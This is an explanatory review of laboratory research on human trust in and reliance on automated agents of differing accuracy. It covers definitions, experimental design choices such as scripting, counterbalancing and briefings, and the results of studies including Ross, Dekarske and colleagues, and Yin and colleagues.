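# Measuring human trust in automated agents of differing capability through repeated trials

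## What do trust, reliance and capability mean in these experiments?

Research on trust in automation examines how people come to depend on machines that do a task for them or advise them on it. These machines, called automated agents, have ranged from autopilots and factory controllers to chatbots. Much of the research consists of laboratory experiments, because they let the experimenter set how good the agent is and observe how people judge it over many rounds of a task, called trials.

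Suppose a participant checks X-ray images of luggage for knives, with advice from two software agents that look alike except for their labels, Blue and Green. Blue is right on 90% of the images and Green on 60%, but the experimenter does not tell her which is more accurate. Working alone, she would be right on about 75%. She would therefore do better overall to take Blue's advice and ignore Green's, but she has to find that out for herself.

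The 90% and the 60% are the agents' *actual capability*, meaning how well each performs the task, as the experimenter sets or measures it. Older studies call this reliability, which is easy to confuse with reliance, something the person does. *Perceived capability* is the participant's own estimate of actual capability, such as the chance that Blue's next answer will be right. People hold such estimates before they have any evidence. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which participants were about to search 200 photographs for a camouflaged soldier. The instructions warned them that their aid was not perfect. Participants who expected help from a computer program predicted it would make about 14 errors (93% correct), while those who expected to see an earlier participant's answers predicted about 46 (77% correct).

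*Trust* is usually defined as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), and the National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) still used it. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See objected that what people do with a machine also depends on their workload and their confidence in their own skill, so calling the act "trust" would mix several causes together. They instead borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, perceived capability is a belief, trust is an attitude, and *reliance* is a behaviour, such as accepting Blue's answer or handing it the whole task.

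*Calibration* is the match between what a person thinks an agent can do and what it can actually do. Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also distinguish calibration from *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust separates better agents from worse ones. If our participant puts both Blue and Green at 80%, her estimates have no resolution. If she says 100% and 70%, she overrates each by ten points but gets the difference between them right, and she will probably choose well. We can make these comparisons because perceived and actual capability share a unit. A trust rating of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 has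 no equivalent measure in the machine, so comparing it with 70% accuracy requires an extra assumption.

*Over-reliance* means using an agent when one would do better without it, and *under-reliance* means not using it when it would help. Older papers call these misuse and disuse. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that there was still no common way to measure them. They themselves count each wrong answer accepted as over-reliance and each right answer rejected as under-reliance. By that count, a participant who accepts everything from Blue over-relies on one picture in ten, although she ends up with 90% correct instead of 75%. Unless she can spot Blue's mistakes, it is hard to see what she should have done differently. The National Academies' committee adds that it can be sensible to depend on a machine that does the job worse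 than a person if it frees the person for something more important.

### How they come apart

In ordinary life, the four often don't change together, so measuring one is not enough to infer the rest.

An agent's perceived capability can differ from its actual capability. A driver whose satnav has been right all year on familiar roads may assume it is just as good in a town full of new one-way streets. Trust can also differ from perceived capability. Someone may believe that an investment app picks shares well and still distrust it because its maker earns a commission on every trade. This is consistent with Lee and See's account, in which trust depends on how the automation works and why someone built it, as well as on how well it performs.

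Trust and reliance are the two that most often differ, and either can be present without the other. A night guard who thinks poorly of the software that monitors the car park may still rely on it, because eight hours of staring at screens is dull. Dzindolet and colleagues predict this kind of reliance when people are bored, tired or overworked. Some of the evidence they cite fits this prediction. In one set of experiments, people over-relied on an automated monitor only when they had two other tasks to do by hand. An operator may also trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on.

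Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found trust without reliance and reliance without trust in the same students. The graduate students they interviewed trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them, for fear of looking foolish. They doubted the AI's answers yet used it constantly because it was private and always available. One called it terrible at maths but said it was the only option at 2 AM. The study shows that the two patterns can occur together and that students can explain why. It cannot show how common this is, because it used self-reported reliance from eight participants, all in computer science.

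The last pair is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes that better information will correct how much people rely on automation. A driver may know that the satnav finds quicker routes than he does and still take his own route because he enjoys it.

### Appraisal errors and intent errors

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish several errors people make when choosing between using a machine and doing the job by hand. In a *recognition error*, the person doesn't notice that they have a choice. More often, people know they have a choice but make the wrong one. In an *appraisal error*, the person misjudges which option would do better. In what the 2002 chapter calls an *action error*, and later work an *intent error*, the person judges correctly but knowingly picks the worse option.

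The soldier-detection task shows why the difference matters. Participants saw each photograph for about three-quarters of a second, said whether it contained a soldier and rated their confidence. They then saw the verdict of the aid, a program described as a contrast detector. After 200 photographs, some participants learned how many errors they and the program had made. Participants then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the program's on ten randomly picked trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct decision. Of those who had learned that the program was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions.

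The 81% alone does not show which error participants made. Some may have disbelieved the figures or expected their luck to change, which would be an appraisal error, but others may have fully believed the figures. When asked for written reasons, 23% of participants in one experiment said they trusted themselves more than the aid. Others gave reasons unrelated to accuracy, including one who thought it "more 'fair'" to earn coupons by his or her own performance. That looks like an intent error, although "error" may be the wrong word for preferring to earn a small reward over collecting a larger one.

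The remedies differ too. Better evidence about the aid can correct an appraisal error, and Dzindolet and colleagues report that feedback on the program's superior performance reduced under-reliance in a follow-up experiment. Such evidence can do little for someone who already accepts it but still does not rely on the aid. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these two groups, so a study needs each participant's estimate of how good the agent is, preferably beside an estimate of their own ability. It also needs a record of what the participant did, because opinions alone would not reveal the second group.

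### A session from briefing to debriefing

Most experiments follow a common outline, and each step rules out another explanation for the results. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), for example, 75 adults had to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

After giving consent, participants answered six questions about how readily they trust machines in general. Without this baseline, an experimenter could mistake an existing difference between the groups for an effect of the agent. The groups' averages were between 69 and 73 out of 100, so they began with similar levels of trust.

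The experimenters then briefed participants, showing them every screen they would see and telling them that the aid was imperfect, but not how accurate it was. A briefing gives everyone the same understanding of the task, so that experimenters don't mistake confusion about the rules for distrust of the agent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), a study in which people solved mazes with an AI's help, also withheld the accuracy figure, because stating it would have shifted trust.

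Participants practise in the *familiarisation phase* so that clumsiness with a new task is not mistaken for a change of opinion about the agent. Yang and colleagues gave participants four practice trials with different pictures from the real test, so that nobody could learn the answers. In the maze study, people practised alone and then with the AI, because participants in the pilot had behaved erratically until they got used to it.

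The participant then completed forty measured trials. In each, she picked one of two pictures, rated her confidence, saw which one the aid suggested and made a final choice. She then learned whether that choice was correct and moved a slider to show how much she trusted the aid. Asking for her own answer first distinguishes reliance from coincidence, because if she would have picked the same picture anyway, her agreement with the aid is no evidence that she relied on it.

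Whether participants see the aid's verdict before or after answering may also change how much they rely on it. In a version of the soldier task where the verdict came first, Dzindolet and colleagues found an error rate of 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which suggests a tendency to over-rely on it. When the verdict came afterwards, the coupon choice showed that people under-relied on the aid. However, the two experiments measured reliance differently, so the order may not fully explain the difference.

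Feedback after each trial, known as outcome feedback, lets participants learn how good the aid is. When there are only two pictures to choose from, a participant who learns whether her own answer was right also learns whether the aid's was. Without feedback, an inaccurate estimate of the aid's ability at the end might reflect a lack of evidence rather than a failure to use it. Whether to give feedback depends on the research question. Yang and colleagues wanted to watch trust change, so they gave feedback throughout. The maze experimenters wanted opinions of the AI to stay stable while they varied other things, so they stopped the feedback after practice.

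Some studies add questions about the task itself. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), participants searched a grid alongside an autonomous searcher. After every trial, they reported how many targets they had found themselves, and later rated their trust in the searcher. The target count helps identify participants who were not really doing the task, whose trust ratings would therefore mean little.

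A *debriefing* at the end of a session tells participants what was staged, so that they don't leave with a false impression. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), people watched videos and filled in trust questionnaires, and afterwards the researchers told them that the videos were staged and that nobody had been in danger. The debriefing has to come after the last rating, because people who know that a scene is staged may judge it differently. An experimenter who has scripted an agent's mistakes should also explain this after the last rating, so that participants don't judge real products by those planned errors.

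### Why one questionnaire at the end is too little

For a long time, most studies measured trust once, after the last trial. Yang and colleagues call this the snapshot view. A single final rating doesn't show how trust changed during the trials. Two participants may both rate their trust in an agent at 60 out of 100 at the end, even though one started at 40 and the other at 90.

A final rating is not a fair average of the experience either. Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. Everyone saw the same two successes, two partial successes and two failures, but in different orders. Ratings given straight after each video averaged about the same in every group, between 3.5 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. At the end, participants rated the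 robot's competence over the whole series:

| Order of the videos | Average rating after each video | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Failures first | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Failures last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

Final trust ratings followed the same pattern. The researchers attributed this to people giving more weight in memory to whatever came last. The participants' lower trust is arguably reasonable, because a robot that keeps getting worse may well fail next time. That reasoning applies less well to competence, because participants were asked about what the robot had already done. In either case, someone who saw only the final ratings would conclude that the third group had seen a worse robot.

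The experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a similar comparison among people who worked with the agent themselves. On the slider after the fortieth trial, average trust was 57 in the group with the 70% aid and 74 in the group with the 80% aid. On the two longer questionnaires that followed, the same groups differed by only three or four points. Ratings varied widely within each group, so the exact differences are somewhat uncertain, but the choice of final instrument clearly affects how far apart two agents seem. The trial-by-trial ratings also showed, as a final score could not, that the aid's overall accuracy had no detectable effect on how far trust moved after a single success or failure. People trusted the weaker aid less by the end because they had seen it fail more often.

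The obvious solution is to measure trust repeatedly, as Lee and Moray did in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) found that the average area under the curve of trust over time captured the whole experience better than a rating at the end. But questions take time, and Luebbers and colleagues warn that asking them too often bores or tires people. The single slider in the picture-recognition experiment was quick enough for participants in the laboratory to finish all forty trials in about nine minutes, but one item may miss aspects of trust that a twelve-item questionnaire would pick up.

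## How do experimenters create agents of differing capability and keep their effects apart?

Most experimenters script their agents' recommendations instead of training real classifiers to the accuracies they want. To make Blue right on 90% of the luggage images and Green right on 60%, an experimenter decides before the session what each agent will recommend on every trial. The participant sees the recommendations as if a program had just worked them out.

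A script lets the experimenter control exactly how often an agent makes mistakes and on which trials, though the mistakes may fall on bags that no real machine would get wrong. A real classifier might score 90% on one set of images and 84% on the next, and its mistakes might cluster on one kind of bag, so that participants could learn when to doubt it. Agents that respond to the participant are even harder to control, because the same program can behave differently with different people.

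### Choosing the levels and placing the mistakes

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, ran a pilot experiment to choose two levels of accuracy for the aids in her main experiment. Participants watched short clips from a robot searching an office building and said whether each showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Six groups of 20 had aids that were right between 75% and 99% of the time. A seventh group worked alone and got about 82% right. Ross wanted one aid that was worse than an unaided person and one that was better, and only the 75% aid was worse. People trusted the 95% and 99% aids significantly more than the 75% one. She chose 95% as the higher level because a 99% aid would have made only one mistake in the main experiment's 60 trials, too few for studying how people react to mistakes.

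Other experimenters have aimed for accuracy levels at which people still judge the agent's advice for themselves. Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021), in *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents*, chose 80% and 20% accuracy after a pilot with 11 people, who followed a better agent without question and ignored a worse one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) set most of its simulated assistants at 66% for a similar reason. None of these figures carries over to other tasks. If people working alone got only half the clips right, an aid that was right 75% of the time would be very good.

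Experimenters next decide whether to fix the number of mistakes or leave it to chance. If each of an agent's 60 recommendations has a 75% chance of being right, about one participant in twenty will see an agent whose accuracy is more than 11 percentage points above or below 75%. A quota avoids this by giving every participant exactly 15 mistakes, in random positions.

Trust depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as the number. The aids in Ross's pilot study made equal numbers of misses (overlooking a threat) and false alarms (reporting one that wasn't there). In her main experiment, people agreed with an agent's next recommendation 95% of the time after a miss but only 80% after a false alarm. Two agents that are both 75% accurate could therefore lose different amounts of trust.

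Ross also made sure that a correct recommendation followed every mistake, so that she could measure whether people gave the agent another chance. This meant that no agent was ever wrong twice in a row, and a participant who noticed had good reason to follow the agent right after an error. Because of a programming fault, the 95% agents made no mistakes on the hardest clips, so their few errors fell where people could spot them more easily. This probably reduced trust in those agents, in which case Ross's results understate the difference between the two levels.

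The agents in Moradinezhad and Solovey's study were animated faces that nodded or frowned at possible answers to quiz questions. Only the first ten questions were easy enough for most people to judge the advice, so on those questions the helpful agent was limited to at most two wrong answers and the unhelpful agent had to give at least two right ones. Without these limits, the helpful agent could by chance have looked useless at the start.

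A script can also separate the effect of an agent's accuracy from the effect of its agreement with the participant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant argued for the correct answer on all or none of the four opening trials, but either way it agreed with the participant's first answer exactly twice.

### Colours, faces and order

Participants who work with several agents need a way to tell them apart, such as a name, a colour or a face. The cue itself should not suggest that one agent is better. Moradinezhad and Solovey used two faces of the same sex and race. Ross told some participants that their two agents were students, and represented the agents with faces averaged from photographs of 65 women and 35 men, partly so that nobody would recognise a classmate.

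People may still like one face or colour more than another. Experimenters usually handle this by *counterbalancing*, which means swapping the roles between participants. Blue would be the accurate agent for half the participants and Green for the other half, so that a general preference for blue helps both capability levels equally.

Experimenters also need to control for the order in which participants meet the agents. Nine of Moradinezhad and Solovey's participants worked with two equally helpful agents, one after the other. On a scale from 10 to 70, they rated their trust in the first at 44 and in the second at 36. If everyone in an experiment met the better agent first, a drop like this would make the second look worse than it was.

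With three agents there are six possible orders, and an experimenter can give each order to a sixth of the participants. A simpler scheme uses three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB), which put every agent in every position once. However, B immediately follows A in two of these orders and never immediately precedes it, so any effect of A on trust in B remains. Using all six orders spreads such effects across the agents but doesn't remove them. If a bad agent lowers trust in a good successor more than a good agent raises trust in a bad one, averaging over orders won't cancel the two effects.

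### Three searchers on two schedules

In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi varied the agent's capability and behaviour together. Their 80 participants searched a hidden grid of 49 purple circles, of which between five and fifteen had orange centres. The participant steered a small spotlight over the grid to find these targets, while the autonomous agent, shown as a coloured disc, moved over the same area. A trial lasted 20 seconds, or 80% of the time a perfect search would take, so the participant could not find every target alone.

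The searcher counted the targets it crossed and reported a share of them, which was its capability. Blue searchers reported 20%, orange 50% and yellow 100%. Participants learned in the tutorial that searchers could vary in ability, but not by how much. They had to work out the percentages by comparing the searcher's report with the true total, which they saw after every trial. The searcher also used one of three movement strategies: going back and forth like a lawnmower, wandering at random, or going straight to each target, which looked much like wandering.

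Capability and strategy are less separate here than they seem. Suppose a grid holds ten targets. One searcher visits all ten and reports half of them, for a total of five. Another wanders over only four and reports them all. The second searcher is less useful, even though its "capability", the share of visited targets it reports, is twice as high.

After some solo practice, each participant did 63 trials in three blocks of 21. For 42 participants, the strategy stayed the same within each block while the capability varied from trial to trial. For the other 38, the capability stayed the same within each block and the strategy varied. After each trial, participants rated their trust in the searcher from 1 to 9.

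People use such scales differently, so the researchers converted each rating to a position within that person's own range. They subtracted her lowest rating and divided by the distance between her lowest and highest, which makes 0 the least she ever trusted a searcher and 1 the most. The averages were:

| Share of targets reported | Capability varied within blocks | Capability constant within blocks |
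|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Participants clearly noticed the differences, although nobody had told them which colour was best. But even the best searcher's average rating was only a little over halfway up people's own range, and capability accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Converting ratings to each person's own range also hides how much they varied, so someone whose ratings ranged from 7 to 9 looks the same as someone whose ratings ranged from 1 to 9.

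The averages in the table amount to a simple linear model, which predicts the same trust whenever a searcher of a given capability appears. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi compared it with a time-series model called ARIMAX. This model also starts from the searcher's capability, but then adjusts its prediction based on how trust moved over the previous two trials, after allowing for capability, and how far off the last three predictions were. It uses changes from one trial to the next, so a slow drift in trust over the session distorts its predictions less.

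The researchers fitted one such model to each group and then tried it on the other group as well. The typical errors, on the scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Error where capability varied within blocks | Error where capability was constant within blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted to the same group | 0.097 | 0.062 |
| Time-series, fitted to the varied group | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Time-series, fitted to the constant group | 0.094 | 0.048 |

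Each time-series model clearly outperformed the linear one on its own group but lost almost all of that advantage on the other group. The model from the varied group did worse than the linear model on the constant group (0.067 against 0.062), and the model from the constant group did only slightly better than the linear model on the varied group (0.094 against 0.097).

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the time-series models, because the linear model was fitted to the group it was tested on. Applying the varied group's three averages to the constant group gives a linear error of about 0.072, so the time-series model transferred slightly better. This is expected, since the time-series model also uses the ratings from the preceding trials.

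The coefficients also cast doubt on whether the models captured something general about trust. They describe a cycle that repeats about every three trials, and Dekarske, Kong and Joshi themselves attribute the cycles in the varied group to the study design. A model partly fitted to one experiment's schedule may not be much use in another. The errors also appear to be for predictions of a group's average rating on each trial. Individual ratings scattered about 0.3 around those averages, so one person's next rating would be much harder to predict.

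Everyone in a group saw the same trials in the same order, with the targets in the same positions. Nobody had an easier grid than anyone else, so the trial-by-trial averages are easy to compare. But all 38 people in the constant-capability group also encountered each searcher at the same stage of the session. If trust rose with practice or fell with boredom, that change would look like an effect of capability in the averages.

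In the other group, all three capabilities appeared in every block, which provides a partial check. The gap between the best and worst searchers was 0.35 in both groups, so time probably did not create much of it. But that group used each strategy in only one stage of the session, so the effect of strategy is hard to separate from the effect of time. The researchers also left strategy out of their final models because they could not separate it cleanly from capability. An earlier study of 14 people, *Human Trust of Autonomous Agent Varies With Strategy and Capability* (Dekarske and Joshi, 2021), had found that both affected trust. Rotating the order of the blocks would have removed most of the doubt about the effect of time without requiring more participants.

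### Separating capability from appetite for risk

An agent can fail because it is bad at the job or because it takes on jobs that are too hard. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, varied these two causes separately. Their 400 online participants played a game with a simulated drone that photographed targets. In each round the drone could go to one of two places, which differed in weather and number of targets.

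A capable drone always succeeded in clear weather, and succeeded 83% of the time in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. A less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. Each kind came in a cautious and a risk-taking version. Both versions chose the place with the higher expected utility, valuing *o* points at (1 − e^(−αo))/α, with α set at 0.8 for the cautious drone and −0.2 for the risk-taking one. Six points are therefore worth only about a quarter more than two to the cautious drone, but nearly five times as much to the risk-taking one, which will fly into a storm for a large reward.

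Each participant met only one of the four types. Over five rounds she predicted what the drone would do, then either let it choose or paid three points to steer it herself, and saw the result. Half the participants believed that another player was choosing the location, although the same software did so in every case. At the end of the survey they picked the description that best fitted their partner. The percentages who picked the right one were:

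| Actual type | Believed it was a robot | Believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, risk-taking | 65% | 75% |
| Capable, cautious | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Less capable, risk-taking | 70% | 65% |
| Less capable, cautious | 52.5% | 25% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so most people learned something from five rounds. The exception was people who saw the less capable, cautious agent and believed it was a person. More than half of them (52.5%) wrongly called it capable and cautious, compared with 22.5% of those who believed it was a robot. An agent that keeps to clear weather gives people few chances to see how badly it would do in a storm. Xie and colleagues also suggest that participants had never seen another agent to compare it with.

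Participants who rated the robot's capability ten points higher rated their trust about four points higher, while a ten-point increase in perceived risk-taking was associated with about two more points of trust. Decisions to delegate depended on whether the robot's risk-taking matched the participant's own preference, which an experiment that varied only the success rate would not have shown. People who preferred the riskier location were more willing to let a robot choose if they thought it took risks, and cautious people were less willing.

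### How one agent affects the view of another

A colour or a face lets people tell two agents apart, but their opinion of one may still affect their opinion of the other, which is called *carry-over*. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez and colleagues, 2022) describes two possibilities for a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. If her trust is component-specific, she loses trust only in the cruise control, but if it is system-wide, she also starts to doubt the car's other automated features.

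Some evidence favours the second possibility. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges, each with its own aid, during a simulated drone flight. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form one overall impression of the pair. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar "one bad apple" effect, in which people who have seen one algorithm perform poorly become less willing to use unrelated ones. It also looks at carry-over between different tasks done by a single AI.

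Ross's main experiment measured how large such effects are. The 329 people in her analysis watched two video feeds at once. Most of them had an agent's recommendation for each feed. Some had two 75% agents, some had two 95% agents, and some had one of each. This let her compare the same agent in good and bad company. She also varied whether people thought the agents were two students, two different robots or two identical ones. Average trust on a nine-point scale was:

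| Supposed agents | 75% agent beside another 75% | 75% agent beside a 95% | 95% agent beside another 95% | 95% agent beside a 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.40 | 6.30 | 6.65 | 7.21 |
| Different robots | 5.71 | 6.15 | 7.34 | 6.64 |
| Identical robots | 5.63 | 5.67 | 7.21 | 6.63 |
| All | 5.59 | 6.03 | 7.07 | 6.84 |

Overall, people trusted the weaker (75%) agent more when it worked beside a better one. They trusted the stronger (95%) agent slightly less when it worked beside a worse one, but that difference could easily be chance. Their behaviour showed the opposite pattern. They agreed with the stronger agent slightly less often when its partner was poor (83% of the time instead of 85%), but a good partner did not change how often they agreed with the weaker agent.

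These effects are small compared with the effect of accuracy, and participants in the mixed groups could still tell the better agent from the worse. Ross had expected people to judge two students most independently and two identical robots least, but the average shift in trust was largest for the students and smallest for the identical robots. Each cell held only about 33 people, and only two of the six shifts were statistically significant: the rise for the weaker student and the fall for the stronger of two different robots. The differences between supposed students and robots therefore need to be replicated before anyone builds on them.

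Carry-over also happens when people meet agents one after another. In Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, a participant and a software partner split a reward if together they transcribed a set number of words. Each privately chose how many to do and paid a cost for every word. The first partner either did at least its half or tried to do less. Everyone then played five rounds with the same second partner. This program had learned from earlier players' choices to predict how many words the participant would transcribe, and it did the rest.

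After one round with the new partner, people whose first partner had been good rated their trust in it at 4.33 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those whose first partner had been bad. This gap narrowed over the remaining rounds, but the difference in behaviour lasted longer. People with a good first partner took on 53% of the work in the second round and 52% in the fifth, while the others took on 59% and 58%.

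Because the second partner adjusted to the participant, the result does not establish that a bad experience affects actions for longer than it affects attitudes. A participant who cautiously did more than her share led the partner to do less, which gave her a reason to remain cautious. After the first round, the two groups were therefore dealing with slightly different agents. A scripted second partner would have made the result easier to interpret.

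Moradinezhad and Solovey found carry-over in the opposite direction. Their 35 participants answered 50 questions with one animated face and 50 with another. People trusted a helpful second agent more when the first had been unhelpful than when the first had also been helpful. Calculated from the published averages, the trust scores were about 56 and 36 out of 70, respectively. This effect is much larger than Ross's, but it is based on nine people in each group. Despite the difference in trust scores, both groups followed the second agent's suggestions about equally often.

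A bad agent lowered trust in the next one in one study and raised it in another, possibly because the gaps in accuracy differed. An agent that is right 80% of the time may seem excellent compared with one that is right 20% of the time, while Ross's 75% and 95% agents may have been too similar for people to distinguish clearly. Timing may also matter. Hafızoğlu and Sen asked about the second partner while people were still getting to know it, whereas Moradinezhad and Solovey analysed ratings from the end of the session, when people could look back and compare. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm either explanation.

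### One agent per participant or several?

Showing each person several agents makes comparison easier and requires fewer people. Suppose that ratings of the same agent have a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that two agents differ by 10 points on average. If each person rates only one agent, the experimenter needs about 128 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If everyone rates both agents and the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 34 are enough, because each person's rating of one agent is compared with her own rating of the other.

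Participants who work with several agents rate each one partly by comparison with the others. The experimenter may want this, because people who choose between two chatbots or supervise several robots make such comparisons anyway. But for someone who will use a single navigation system for years, a rating that depends on comparison with a much worse system in the laboratory is less informative.

If each participant uses only one agent, effects cannot carry over from other agents in the experiment. People can also judge an agent without another to compare it with, at least when the difference in capability is large. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from either an accurate or an inaccurate model, and those with the accurate model trusted it more. But Xie and colleagues' results suggest that smaller differences can go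 undetected. Participants also compare the agent with software they have used before, and the experimenter usually knows little about that experience.

A compromise is to give every participant several agents in counterbalanced order and analyse the first one separately. Ratings of the first agent are free of carry-over from the second if the experimenter collects them before the second agent appears. Moradinezhad and Solovey handed out a questionnaire at that point, but based their published analysis on the final one.

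## What should participants be told about an agent's capability beforehand?

An experimenter who has scripted Blue to be right on 90% of the luggage images still has to decide what to say about it before the first trial. The main options, with wording that would suit Blue, are:

| Briefing | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | "Blue will give you its advice on each image." |
| Only that it can err | "Blue is not perfect and will sometimes be wrong." |
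| A true accuracy | "In earlier tests, Blue was right on 90% of images." |
| A false accuracy | "In earlier tests, Blue was right on 60% of images." |
| Strengths and limits | "Blue finds most knives but often misses one that lies edge-on to the scanner." |
| A label | "Blue is an AI", "Blue is an expert screener" or "Blue is a trainee" |

### What people expect of a machine nobody has described

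The first option is not neutral, because people who aren't told how capable an agent is rely on what they expect of machines in general. The participants who expected the soldier-detecting program to be 93% accurate, for example, had been told only what it did and that it was not perfect.

In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) found similar expectations without describing any particular machine. They gave 53 students a general definition of automation and asked how often an automated system would perform as intended. The average answer was about 89%. Some students had cash machines or car navigation systems in mind, and Mayer and colleagues warn that people may judge complex, unfamiliar systems by simple ones they know.

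These expectations were easy to change. Each student then heard one of two descriptions of a system for loading trucks in a warehouse. One described an industry-standard system that was built by a company with decades of experience and would make no errors. The other described an untested prototype built by a young company. The average expectation rose from 90% to 95% in the first group and fell from 87% to 72% in the second. Expectations also varied much more in the second group, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points compared with 4 in the first. A vague description is therefore unlikely to give all participants the same low expectation.

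High expectations can make an agent's first mistakes more damaging. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that people stopped trusting an automated aid after seeing it make a mistake, even when it did better than people. But experimenters can't assume that participants will have high expectations, because some earlier researchers found that people expected little of automation.

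Experimenters can ask participants before the first trial what they expect of the agent. Mayer and colleagues' questionnaire has separate items on how often the system will be correct and how often the participant plans to rely on it. The experimenter can then compare later estimates of accuracy with what participants first expected. Without that baseline, a group that estimates the agent's accuracy at 88% after forty trials might seem to have learned it well, when they had expected 88% from the start. Asking may itself make participants pay more attention to accuracy. To check for this, an experimenter can ask only half the participants and see whether the two halves behave differently.

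Many experimenters say only that the agent can err, but even this can hint at how reliable it is. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, had 100 adults choose which enemy unit to engage on a simulated battlefield, with recommendations from an automated aid. The briefing described the aid's reliability only as high but not perfect. The aid was right on all of the first 50 trials and on 80% of the next 200. Participants working alone had got about 83% right, so the aid was slightly less accurate than they were for most of the experiment, and it would have been safer to describe it only as not perfect.

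Warning people that an agent is imperfect can also change how they react to its mistakes. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu in which some pilots were warned that their automated system was imperfect. After it made errors, these pilots reduced their reliance on it less than pilots who had not been warned. Two experiments on how people respond to an agent's first error could therefore get different results if only one of them warns its participants.

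### True and false accuracy figures

Telling participants an agent's accuracy beforehand should give them all the same starting point. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how much people use this figure, and whether they still use it after seeing the agent perform. The 1,994 online participants predicted whether people at forty speed dates would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large earlier data set, while others were told nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same forty predictions from the model. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

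Before that screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched when their first answer differed from the model's. After the screen, it explained only 1.4%.

The group given no accuracy figure behaved much like the groups that had read 60% or 70%. This is surprising if people expect machines to be right about 90% of the time. People may expect less of software that predicts romance than of software that loads trucks. The participants may also have thought the model was good but trusted their own judgement of people more. Asking them to estimate the model's accuracy beforehand would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

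Two further experiments varied the model's score on the feedback screen. In the first, with 757 participants, the stated accuracy still mattered after people learned that the model had got everything right. After they learned that it had got only 55% right, there was no longer a detectable difference between those who had read 60% and those who had read 90%. The second, with 1,042 participants, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap made a difference even after a score of 55%. The model's score also affected how often people followed the model afterwards, whichever figure they had read. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had scored higher, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

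Participants may have given too much weight to the results they saw on the screen. The stated accuracy figures came from tests on 500 speed daters. If a model gets 450 of those right and then 16 out of 20 new cases, its overall accuracy is 89.6%, barely below the original 90%. But participants knew only that the earlier data set was large, and a model can do worse on new cases than in its original tests. Someone who suspected this had good reason to give the recent results extra weight.

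In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told participants that an automated system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, depending on their group, when it was actually 75% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and the other four. At the start, participants expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of the group told 90% no longer differed from the true figure. The group told 60% continued to underestimate the system's reliability until the end of both experiments.

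Both false figures were wrong by 15 percentage points, so the size of the error cannot explain why only one had a lasting effect. Perhaps people notice mistakes more than successes, so a machine's mistakes would keep confirming low expectations but soon contradict high ones.

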